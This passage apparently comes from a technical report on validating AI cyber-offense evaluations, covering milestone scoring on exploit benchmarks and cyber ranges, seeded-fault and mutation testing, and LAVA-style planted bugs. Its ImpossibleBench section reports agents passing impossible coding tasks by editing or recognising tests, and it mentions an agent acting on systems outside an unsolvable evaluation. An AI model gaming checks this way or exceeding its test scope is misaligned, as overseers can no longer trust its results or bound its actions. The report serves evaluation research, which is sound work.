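Roughly 40 InterCode tasks counted as "hard" because the models succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts. A language model scanned the transcripts and found failed internet access in almost all of these tasks but in very few easy ones. The missing connection may therefore have made some of the tasks hard.

### A study of failures before the step of interest

In a long attack, an early failure leaves every later skill untested. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that separate failures before the relevant step from failures after it. The main task is meant to test whether an agent can retain and reuse what it finds. The agent must find a randomly generated value on one of several services, take 2, 8 or 20 further actions, and then use the value to obtain the final result. A run in which the agent never finds the value doesn't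 test this skill, so the researchers record whether the value appeared in the agent's output. They call reaching this point "exposure".

Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. Flash saw the value it needed to reuse in only six runs, and it completed five of those. The other nine runs failed without testing reuse, so they give no evidence about how well Flash reuses information, even though the overall scores make it seem bad at this.

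One possible cause, seen in the transcripts, was that Flash kept trying to log in through SSH, a remote-login service, instead of exploring the web services that led to the value. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues generated 92 new versions of the eight-action task and ran each under three conditions. In the first, the agent received a hint after its second command, which explained which services were web services and which was SSH, but not where the value was. In the second, it received a placebo message of the same length with no useful content. In the third, it received no message. The researchers then repeated the experiment unchanged with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

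| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, with the hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Saw the value, with the placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Completed the task, with the hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task, with the placebo | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Completed the task after seeing the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

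The totals are below 92 because the researchers excluded pairs in which their own software failed. The effect on seeing the value would remain statistically significant for both models whatever the missing runs had shown.

The diagnosis holds up well for the older model. Among the runs that saw the value, 86 of 88 hinted runs and 56 of 57 placebo runs completed the task. The runs that needed help to find the value apparently did just as well afterward as those that found it unaided, rather than failing at a later step.

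The newer model, by contrast, almost always found the value without the hint, found it less often with the hint, and usually failed afterwards. Shao and colleagues don't establish why. The model may have reused the value poorly, or the scaffold may have constrained it by keeping the limits set for the older model, including 1,024 output tokens per response. Evaluators can't assume that an explanation of one model's failures applies to its successor.

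Another task was meant to show how agents respond when the same approach gives an ambiguous result twice. No agent got that far in any of the 20 runs, because agents generally switched to another approach after the first ambiguous result. They still completed the task in 18 runs, so the completion rate did not reveal that the situation it was meant to test had never occurred.

Whether to count a failure that occurs before the agent reaches the skill being tested depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model cannot complete an attack alone, the failure should count, because Flash's fixation on SSH is a real weakness. If the claim is about reusing information, the run provides no evidence. If the claim is about what a person could do with the model's help, the hinted runs are more relevant, because someone with modest technical knowledge could supply the same hint.

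### Milestones in ExploitBench and DeepRed

Evaluators can record milestones in ordinary benchmarks too. Milestones show roughly where a run stopped, and they can distinguish between models that would all score zero for completion.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit development into 16 capabilities in five tiers. It contains 41 known flaws in the V8 engine, with V8's normal defences switched on. The agent sees the fix for each flaw, which reveals where the flaw is. A program tests most capabilities directly. For example, to check whether an agent can read memory anywhere in the process, the program hides a random number outside V8's sandbox (the region meant to contain an attack) and requires the agent's code to return it.

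Each model had three runs per flaw. The table gives the number of flaws on which selected models reached each stage in at least one run.

| Model | Ran the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained a foothold inside the sandbox | Reached beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
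| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns show that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly stopped at the edge of the sandbox, while MiniMax M2.7 rarely even triggered the flaw. In the last column alone, all the models except Mythos Preview would look the same. Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits also serve as positive controls for those 18 flaws, since it worked in the same environment with the same limits.

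Lee and Brumley limited each ExploitBench run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They chose a turn limit because, with a time limit, a slow connection to a model's provider would leave the model fewer chances to act. They note that the number of turns in ExploitGym's two-hour runs varied about eightfold between models. They doubt that the turn limit explains the failures in ExploitBench, because unsuccessful runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left.

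But a model that leaves turns unused may have given up early. In a separate set of runs, the software prompted models to continue when they stopped and to submit whatever they had. GPT-5.5 then gained a foothold inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, so its original score understated what it could do at that stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, probably in part because connection failures that ended its runs early roughly tripled. None of the publicly available models ran code of its choice in response to the prompts, but GPT-5.5 did so for one flaw when it used Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

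DeepRed takes its milestones from published walkthroughs. They include recovering a password and opening a first command shell on the target. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten practice machines, giving each model three runs of up to 60 steps per machine. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the milestones on average, and the weakest model reached 5%. No model had captured the final flag on any of the machines in preliminary tests, so completion rates would probably have been uninformative.

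Several models used nearly all of their 60 steps, so the limit might have held them back. Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. This makes it less likely that the limit held them back, although runs with a higher limit would be better evidence.

In DeepRed, one language model summarises the log and another, the judge, decides which milestones the agent reached. The researchers measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 between people and 0.72 between people and the best pair of models. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was below zero with every judge tested, probably because the summaries left out or distorted technical evidence. ExploitBench avoids this problem because its programs test the agent's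 code instead of relying on an account of the run.

### Progress that milestones miss

A walkthrough describes how one person solved a task, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that it may cover only one of several workable routes. If the walkthrough's author guessed a password and the agent gets in through a faulty upload page, the agent may earn no credit for real progress. Their judge scores results and doesn't require particular tools, and they saw no alternative routes in the runs they read. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents reached at most a third of the milestones and so had few chances to find another route.

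ExploitBench depends less on a particular walkthrough, but it can still miss progress. Flaws in V8's compiler often make it produce wrong code without causing a crash, so an agent may trigger one and get no credit. The tests of memory access and code execution require an exploit to work in three randomised rounds, which excludes unreliable ones. The final test also rejects an exploit that launches an existing program. Lee and Brumley chose these last two rules because they want to measure how close an agent gets to a dependable attack on a real browser. They recommend ExploitGym's test for counting every flaw that lets an agent run code by any means.

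Counting milestones also treats them as equally hard. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* instead has a scenario's authors rate each step from 0 to 10 by how hard it would be for people. Its example is a ten-step scenario that imitates a Russian espionage group. Using stolen credentials to reach a second computer scores 3.4, and a later data-collection step scores 0.8. Difficulty rises roughly exponentially with the score, so an agent that completes the easy steps may be much further from finishing than the percentage of steps it has completed suggests.

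### Average steps and full completions on The Last Ones

The Last Ones is an AISI cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average as Mythos Preview but would never take over the network. A model could also match Mythos Preview's completion rate while averaging fewer than 10 steps, if it completed three runs and got nowhere in the other seven.

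Full completions matter more for the claim that a model can carry out the attack alone, but the average number of steps completed is more useful when completions are rare. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and uses five runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. By the earlier calculation, five runs without a completion would be compatible with a true completion rate of up to 45%, so the number of steps completed provides most of the information.

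Help Net Security reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On The Last Ones, the difference between six completions and three could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37).

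AISI has since built harder ranges. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI's description of The Last Ones as a "small, weakly defended network". The hardest new range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. In results from December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Before the other two models succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been weak evidence about its skill, because nobody had shown that a route existed.

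Zero Energy also shows how an agent can bypass an expected milestone. AISI intended the models to take over some outward-facing machines first, but Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let them skip this step and reach protected systems by faking connections that appeared to come from inside the network. A milestone for the outward-facing machines would have recorded no progress in a run that ended with full control of the target.

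AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolds or larger budgets might improve them. But the router fault made the range easier than AISI intended, so the results are not strictly a lower bound on how the models would do against the network as designed.

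## Seeded-fault testing

A validation check that finds nothing wrong with an environment may have missed a fault. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by planting known faults and counting how many the check reports. This gives an estimate of e, the share of broken tasks that pass a check. Solution scripts alone cannot provide that estimate.

Tu and colleagues measured what BenchGuard missed by checking it against faults that experts had already found in a biology benchmark. Few suites have had an expert review like this, but testers can plant faults themselves to get a list of known faults without one.

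### Error seeding

The method began as a way to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who proposed it in internal memoranda, and traces it to surveys of animal populations. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can add some marked fish, let them mix with the rest and cast a net. If the net catches a quarter of the marked fish, it has probably caught about a quarter of the others too.

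In a program, the marked fish are errors that someone inserts on purpose. A debugger then looks for errors without knowing how many are planted or which ones they are. Let t be the number of planted errors, s the number of errors of either kind that the debugger finds, and c the number of planted errors among them. If planted and native errors are equally easy to find, planted errors should make up about the same share of the debugger's finds as of all N errors in the program. So c/s is roughly t/N, which gives Mills's estimate:

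N ≈ s × t / c

N includes the planted errors, so the estimated number of native errors is N − t.

In the 1977 report's example, a program has 80 native errors and 20 planted ones. The debugger finds 25 errors, 6 of them planted. The estimated total is 25 × 20 / 6, or about 83 errors. Subtracting the 20 planted errors leaves an estimate of 63 native errors, compared with the true 80. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimated total would have been 100, which is correct, and if 4 had been, it would have been 125. With numbers this small, a single planted error changes the estimate considerably, and the report recommends combining several trials for more precision.

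The estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that nobody introduces new errors while fixing old ones. The first assumption may be wrong, according to the report, because some errors turn up quickly and others "consistently resist" discovery. If the planted errors are easier to find than the native ones, the estimate will be too low.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing uses planted faults to grade a program's tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. For example, it might change a password limit from "at most 100 characters" to "fewer than 100 characters". A test that checks that a password of exactly 100 characters is accepted will fail on the altered copy and so catch the change. If every test still passes, the tests have a gap, unless the change makes no difference to what the program does. The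 mutation score is the share of altered copies that the tests catch.

Real faults are often larger than one altered comparison, so the method relies on two assumptions. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues) assumes that a competent programmer who understood the task wrote the program, so if the program is wrong, it is "close" to being right. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes the coupling effect, in which tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones.

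In a cyber environment, the first assumption means that a broken task usually has a dead service or a missing file but otherwise works. The coupling effect would mean that a check that detects one missing file also detects a missing folder. Both are plausible, but the coupling effect can fail when one fault hides another. For example, running a reference solution normally reveals a dead web server, but not if the flag is also hardcoded in the solution script.

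### Planted vulnerabilities and planted defects

Cyber evaluators can plant a vulnerability with a known exploit in the target to test whether the environment records a successful exploit. They can also plant a defect in the environment or the oracle, such as a missing tool, to test whether the validation checks detect it.

| | Planted vulnerability | Planted defect |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A web server with an administrator password that the evaluator knows | A blocked route between the workstation and the web server |
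| What the evaluator runs | The known exploit, through the agent's interface | The usual validation checks |
| Correct result | The oracle records a success | The checks report a problem |
| Meaning of any other result | The environment can lose a real success | The checks can pass a broken environment |

A capture-the-flag challenge with a reference solution already has a planted vulnerability. Planting another is more useful where nobody knows of an exploit, as on most of ExploitGym's tasks or on a cyber range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route. An evaluator could copy the range, put a weak password on its most important machine and run a script that logs in and takes control. If the oracle records a success, it can detect control of that machine. The test doesn't show whether an attacker could have reached the machine without the weak password.

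Planting a defect in an environment tests whether the evaluator's checks can detect it, but provides no information about the attack itself. In the file-server challenge, the evaluator might delete the file that holds the flag and then run the usual pre-evaluation checks. If they all pass, they would also have passed an environment that lost the file by accident.

An environment can do well on planted vulnerabilities even if its checks miss many planted defects. Such an environment works now, but if a later update breaks it, the checks may not detect the failure.

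### Confirming that a fault took effect

A planted fault that has no effect distorts the detection rate, because a check that correctly reports no problem is counted as a miss. Recent studies therefore set conditions that a planted fault must meet before it counts. The studies described here worked with software plugins, coding tasks and customer-service agents, so using their methods in cyber evaluation applies them outside the settings where they were tested.

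*EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026) tested checks on plugins for educational software. It used 120 clean plugins and 40 mutation operators, which are rules for introducing one particular fault, such as collecting usage data without consent. The operators cover eight families of fault, including privacy, security and missing records. Kadir treats each operator as a "measured instrument" that itself needs testing, so a fault counts only if a separate program confirms that the intended fault is present and that nothing has changed in the other seven families. All 4,800 combinations of operator and plugin met these conditions, and Kadir used 1,440 of them.

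Conventional checks, which covered basic function, security and outside software components, caught 25.3% of the planted faults. They caught every security and component fault but none of the faults in the other six families. After Kadir added checks for rules specific to these plugins, the detection rate rose to 100%. Neither set of checks rejected any of the 120 clean plugins, which puts a 95% upper limit of 3.1% on the false-alarm rate.

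The 25.3% is more informative than the 100%. The same specification determined both what counted as a fault and what the added checks looked for, so a perfect score mainly shows that the two agree. Kadir warns against reading it as evidence that the checks would discover real defects. He also ran a general-purpose security scanner on 16 real vulnerabilities in Moodle, a widely used learning platform, and it found none of them. That scanner was only one component of the conventional checks, and it used different rules for a different programming language, so the result doesn't measure the full set.

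*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) plants faults in the oracle, which here is the set of tests that decides whether an agent's program for a coding task is correct. The altered tests contradict the written instructions, so a correct program fails. In one task, the correct count of certain whole numbers was 2, but the altered test required 3. In another version of the method, the altered tests require both the right answer and a wrong one, so a correct program still fails.

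Zhong and colleagues used a language model to change the tests, so they needed to confirm that the changes worked. For tasks from SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, they ran the altered tests on the known correct repair and on an empty one, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the single-answer changes and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because one of the two repairs passed. Without this step, a legitimate repair could have passed a supposedly impossible task and been counted as cheating. They couldn't run this check on tasks from their other source, which had no standard solutions.

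### What agents do with an impossible task

Zhong and colleagues built these tasks to measure cheating. Because no honest answer can pass, every recorded success means the agent broke the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing a program that recognises them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests.

An evaluator who took a model's recorded success as proof that a task was solvable would therefore have approved three quarters of a set of impossible tasks. The rate depends heavily on the set-up. Agents could read and edit the tests, and hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing. In a cyber evaluation, agents usually can't read or edit the oracle. GPT-5 also passed only 2.9% of the single-answer tasks from the other source, a set of self-contained programming problems.

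The cyber equivalent is a target with its intended weakness repaired and the flag still in place. No attack through that weakness can succeed, so a recorded success means that the agent found another vulnerability or that the flag leaked, and reading the run shows which. In the first case, the target was solvable, and the evaluator has learned of a native vulnerability.

An agent given an impossible target may act on systems outside the test, as happened in AISI's accidentally unsolvable evaluation. Zhong and colleagues' coding tasks mostly didn't carry this risk. A script that tries the old exploit is a safer first test than a capable agent. If an agent is needed, giving it a way to report the task as faulty may help. When Zhong and colleagues offered this option on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though the option made much less difference for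 Claude Opus 4.1.

### Faults that a checker could have found

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) adds the condition that a fault must be revealable. It plants false information in what the agents' tools return during τ-bench's customer-service tasks. In one kind of fault, the agent asks an airline's booking system to change a flight, and the system reports success but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent can discover the error by looking up the booking again.

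He et al. counted a fault only if the false information mattered to the task and the agent could have found contradicting evidence before first using that information. They required a recorded sequence of steps that produced this evidence using only the agent's tools and permissions. They examined candidates until they had 30 faults of each of four kinds. The planted fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

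The main analysis of the flight-change fault covers 141 runs. In 101 of them, the agent relied on the false confirmation.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs in which it relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before first using the confirmation | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only the 17 runs in the first row show an agent disregarding evidence it already had. In the other 84, the agent acted on the confirmation before seeing anything that contradicted it. The two failures call for different remedies, since agents in the first group need to weigh evidence better and those in the second need to look up the booking. An interface cue to look up the booking again also affected whether agents did so. In a paired comparison with four of the models, they looked it up again in 61 of 115 runs with the cue and 18 of 115 without it.

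A validation check can miss a planted defect because it never uses the defective part or because it ignores the resulting error. Suppose the evaluator removes the public page that names the backup file. A solution script with the file name written into it never requests the page, so it doesn't detect the removal. Another script requests the page, receives an error and continues. The first script needs an extra step that requests the page, and the second needs to stop when it receives an error.

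He and colleagues excluded faults that they had not shown could be revealed, because they wanted to study how agents respond to evidence. An evaluator measuring a set of checks should count such faults, as long as they took effect, because a native fault could occur in the same place. For example, if the checks never examine the instructions, a wrong server address seeded there should count as a miss, because excluding it would make the checks look better than they are.

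### Altered solutions as a test of the oracle

Evaluators can also alter the solution instead of the environment. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-ABS* with SWE-bench Verified, where the oracle is a set of tests that runs on each proposed repair. They first had a language model write extra tests. A model then altered the known correct repairs in ways that still passed the original tests. Three language models voted on whether each altered repair was relevant to the reported bug and whether it behaved the same way as the correct one.

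This vote determines what an altered repair can reveal about the tests:

- If it behaves like the correct repair but fails, the tests are too strict.
- If it behaves differently but passes, the tests are too permissive.

Yu and colleagues loosened the tests that were too strict and wrote new tests to reject the faulty repairs. In one task, the correct repair converts a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 agent-written repairs that lacked the conversion passed. Those repairs failed a new test that used a numerical password.

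Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. These figures depend on the votes and the new tests being right. If the models wrongly voted that a correct alternative was faulty, a test written to reject it would also reject good repairs.

The 20% figure concerns false positives. To interpret failed runs in a cyber evaluation, an evaluator also needs to test altered solutions that should still pass. In the earlier web-server example, the evaluator could change the reference solution so that it takes over the server without creating an administrator account. If the oracle rejects this version, it is too strict for a test of whether the agent can take over the server. If the oracle accepts a version that stops just before the takeover, it is too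 permissive.

### A procedure for cyber environments

The following procedure measures how well the validation checks detect planted defects.

1. **Define the fault classes.** Use the parts of the environment, past faults and the logs of failed runs to list what can break. The table below gives one planted defect for each of five classes in the file-server challenge.
2. **Run the controls on an intact copy.** The reference solution is the positive control and should produce a recorded success. A run that submits a wrong flag is a negative control and should produce a recorded failure. If either gives the wrong result, repair the environment before planting anything. He and colleagues similarly ran a faulty version of a task only with models that had solved the intact version.
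3. **Plant one defect in a fresh copy.** With two defects in the same copy, an alarm about one could hide a miss of the other.
4. **Confirm that the defect took effect.** Use a method that is independent of the checks under test. If those checks decide which defects count, the defects they can't see will drop out and the detection rate will be 100% by construction.
5. **Conceal the defects from the checkers.** Mix the broken copies with intact ones and don't tell reviewers how many there are of each. Remove anything that gives a defect away to a program or a language model, such as a folder called "broken" or a recent modification date on one file. Kadir confirmed that his checks reached the same decisions after he removed the labels that recorded where each plugin came from.
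6. **Run the usual checks and count the detections by class.** Count a detection only if the report identifies the planted defect, because a complaint about something else may be a false alarm or a native fault. Record alarms on intact copies separately.
7. **Restore and recheck the environment.** Return to a saved copy instead of undoing the changes by hand, and run the controls again. A forgotten defect could make the real task unsolvable, and a forgotten vulnerability could give agents a route that the evaluator didn't intend.

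| Fault class | Planted defect | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Delete the file that holds the flag | Look for the file on the server |
| Tools | Remove the program that sends web requests | Try to start it from the agent's account |
| Network | Block the workstation's route to the server | Try to connect from the workstation |
| Instructions | Give the wrong server address | Compare it with the server's real address |
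| Oracle | Change one character of the expected flag | Submit the real flag and see whether it fails |

Steps 5 and 6 are different for planted vulnerabilities. The known exploit already uses the weakness, so nobody has to find it and there is nothing to conceal. The evaluator counts how many working exploits the oracle records as successes.

Some of the intact copies should contain harmless changes, such as a renamed file that no part of the task uses. Otherwise a checker could do well by reporting every copy that differs from the original. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* to test language models as judges of computer programs. They planted single defects in copies of programs that a programming contest had accepted, and changed other copies in ways that did not affect what the programs did.

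Amin and colleagues found that a judge's general accuracy poorly predicts whether it notices defects. Claude scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.77 at distinguishing accepted programs from rejected ones, a difference within the margin of error. On the planted defects, Claude scored 0.84 and Gemini 0.75, and their margins of error did not overlap. An evaluator who picked the judge that agreed more with past verdicts could have chosen the one that misses more defects.

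A language-model checker should also examine each defect more than once. He et al. repeated runs with the same fault and model, and the timing of the contradicting evidence varied within 11 of the 89 groups of repeats. An ordinary script is more consistent, although a race condition in the environment can make its results vary too.

### A worked example with 20 planted defects

Suppose an evaluator follows this procedure, seeding four defects in each of the five classes and confirming that all 20 took effect. The checks detect 16 of them, a detection rate of 80%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample, runs from about 58% to 92%.

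The interval assumes that the defects are independent and equally likely to be detected. If one connection test decides the result for all four network defects, those four provide little more information than one. The interval also assumes that the evaluator correctly judged which reports are detections.

The same checks also find 8 faults that nobody planted. If these native faults are as easy to detect as planted ones, the checks have found about 80% of them, so there are about 10 in total and 2 remain undiscovered. In the notation of Mills's estimate, t is the 20 faults planted, c is the 16 planted faults found, and s is the 24 faults found in all. N is therefore 24 × 20 / 16 = 30, and subtracting the 20 planted faults leaves 10. The estimate also assumes that all 8 are genuine faults. If two are false alarms, the estimated number of native faults falls to 7.5.

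The estimate of 2 undiscovered faults is very uncertain. A detection rate of 92% would imply about 9 native faults in total, and a rate of 58% would imply about 14, so between 1 and 6 could remain undiscovered. Even if the evaluator knew the rate was exactly 80%, the number remaining would be uncertain because of chance. If every total was equally plausible beforehand, there would be a 13% probability that no faults remain and a 4% probability that more than five do.

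The average can also conceal a class that the checks handle badly. The 16 detections and 8 native faults might be distributed like this:

| Fault class | Planted | Detected | Native faults found | Estimated native total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tools | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Network | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Oracle | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 20 | 16 | 8 | 11.3 |

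Applying Mills's estimate to each class separately gives a total of 11.3 native faults instead of 10. About three of the 3.3 undiscovered faults are in the instructions, so the evaluator knows where to look. This pattern is likely if the checks are mainly solution scripts, since running a script doesn't test the instructions. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* also includes models that divide errors into categories of difficulty for cases where a single detection rate is unrealistic.

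Four defects per class are enough to suggest a weakness but not to measure it. One of the four defects in the instructions was detected, which gives a Wilson interval of 5% to 70% for the detection rate. For the three classes in which all four were detected, the interval is 51% to 100%. Kadir planted at least 170 faults in each family, which is feasible when a program creates them and each check takes seconds. In a cyber range that takes an hour to rebuild, testing 170 defects in each of five classes would take 850 hours of machine time, so an evaluator may prefer to concentrate on the classes where faults have occurred before.

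The detection rate can also be used in the earlier calculation of how likely a task is to be solvable once it has passed its checks. Suppose again that 90% of tasks are solvable before checking and that every solvable task passes. If the planted defects represent the ways tasks become unsolvable, then e is 0.2, and a task that passes has a 97.8% chance of being solvable. Using the ends of the detection rate's Wilson interval instead gives 95.6% and 99.1%.

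The regulator in Kaur's example needed checks that catch at least 91% of broken tasks. With 16 detections out of 20, the evaluator can't tell whether the checks meet that requirement. Even if the checks missed nothing, the evaluator would have to plant at least 39 defects for the lower end of the Wilson interval to reach 91%, and at least 73 for it to reach 95%.

After finding that the checks miss faults in the instructions, the evaluator might add a program that compares the server address in the prompt with the real one. Planting the same wrong address again would show only that this program runs. A fair test needs faults that were not used to design the repair, such as a wrong file name or a missing password. Kadir set aside one fault-producing operator from each of his eight families while he developed the checks. In a later test on all 120 clean plugins, these operators produced 960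 faults. The conventional checks caught 25% of them, and the full set caught all of them.

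## Whether planted faults represent real ones

In the example with 20 planted defects, the evaluator assumed that the checks catch native faults at the same 80% rate as planted ones, so the 8 native faults they found implied that about 2 were undiscovered. If the checks catch only 40% of native faults, the same 8 imply a total of 20, with 12 undiscovered.

With a lower native rate, passing the checks is also weaker evidence that a task works. The last column below again assumes that 90% of tasks are solvable before the checks and that every solvable task passes.

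| Native faults that the checks catch | Native total implied by 8 found | Undiscovered | Chance that a task that passed is solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 97.8% |
| 60% | 13.3 | 5.3 | 95.7% |
| 40% | 20 | 12 | 93.8% |
| 20% | 40 | 32 | 91.8% |

The results on the planted faults are the same in every row, so they can't show which row applies. Most research on how planted and native faults differ is about tools that search programs for security bugs. It shows how planting can mislead, but it did not test AI models and can't supply a detection rate for a cyber environment.

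### How LAVA plants bugs

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. To measure how many bugs a fuzzer misses, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know, and these are scarce. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) reports that another group took about six months to collect 14 well-documented historical bugs. The LAVA system can plant a bug in a small program in about 15 seconds.

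1. Run the program on a sample input and track where each byte of the input goes.
2. Find bytes that the program reads but barely uses, so that changing them doesn't change what the program does next.
3. Pick a later point in the run where the program calls a function that a wrong value could make read or write outside its memory.
4. Add code that carries the unused bytes to that point and corrupts the call if they equal a chosen four-byte value.
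5. Compile the program and confirm that an input containing the value crashes it.

In one example, a utility that identifies file types crashes if the first four bytes of a file spell "lava". Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses at random is very unlikely to find the right one.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues judged realism mainly by where in a program's run the bugs occurred and how much of the program's normal data flow they preserved. A large share of the bugs did well on both, but neither measures how hard a bug is to find.

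LAVA's best-known test set, LAVA-M, consists of four small utilities with many bugs in each. *Of Bugs and Baselines* (moyix, 2018), written by a LAVA co-author, shows how easy these bugs are to find. The four-byte value that triggers each bug is stored in the compiled program, so a short script can extract all such constants into a dictionary, a list of values for the fuzzer to try. Another method is to make the program compare the value one byte at a time. The fuzzer can then tell when it has guessed a byte correctly, and needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

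Given a dictionary, the popular fuzzer AFL found nearly all the bugs in three of the four utilities in an hour each. The fourth had 2,136 bugs, and simple tricks found 1,731 (81%) in 24 hours. All the techniques together found 93.7%. moyix suspects these results reflect flaws in the test set more than the quality of the tools.

Checks on a cyber environment could get inflated scores in the same way. If every planted defect is a deleted file, a program that compares the current file list with an old one will catch them all but would miss a wrong address in the prompt.

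### Differences between planted and native bugs

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers on fuzzers and found problems in every evaluation. They also ran their own experiments, which took more than 50,000 hours of processor time. In one program, they traced about 57,000 crashing inputs to nine native bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 of these inputs and another for only two. Some bugs turned up in every run, but no run found all nine. A detection rate for native bugs therefore averages over faults that vary widely in how easy they are to find, and those still undiscovered will tend to be the hard ones.

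*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 real memory bugs from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The artificial bugs came from LAVA-M, from a bug-finding competition called Rode0day that uses later versions of LAVA, and from the Cyber Grand Challenge, for which experts wrote flawed programs by hand.

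| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Cyber Grand Challenge | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program transforms the input on the way to the bug | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |
| Share of fixed values compared with the input that are 32-bit integers | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |

Real bugs also tend to require the program to be in a particular state. For example, a program may crash only if it tries to use memory it has already released. The bugs in LAVA-M and Rode0day can be triggered without first putting the program in such a state.

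Geng and colleagues then changed one LAVA-M utility to resemble real programs more closely and ran AFL on each version five times, for five hours each. More realistic comparisons made the bugs much easier to find, because about half of the comparisons in real programs involve a single character. When the program transformed its input first, AFL found nothing, but it had found so little in the original that the difference was not statistically significant. With both changes, AFL produced fewer crashes than with the realistic comparisons alone but more than with the input transformation alone, and the number differed significantly from the original. Planted faults can therefore be either harder or easier to find than is realistic. The experiment covered only one small utility and one fuzzer, so it can't show which error is more common.

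The largest comparison, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021), used 733,000 hours of processor time to run eight fuzzers on 20 programs from LAVA-M and Rode0day. In one set of day-long runs, adding a dictionary raised the number of planted bugs AFL found from 15 of 861 (2%) to 655 (76%).

The Rode0day programs also contained at least 50 publicly known native bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because most of the native bugs needed a memory checker that the experiment did not use. Seventeen needed different command-line options, so no input could have triggered them.

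The positions of the bugs are better evidence of a real difference. In three programs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. LAVA plants bugs along a path it has already seen the program take, which keeps them close to easily reached code. In one of the three programs, two native bugs lay at least two functions further in. Improved fuzzers later found three of the four known native bugs in that program, but only occasionally.

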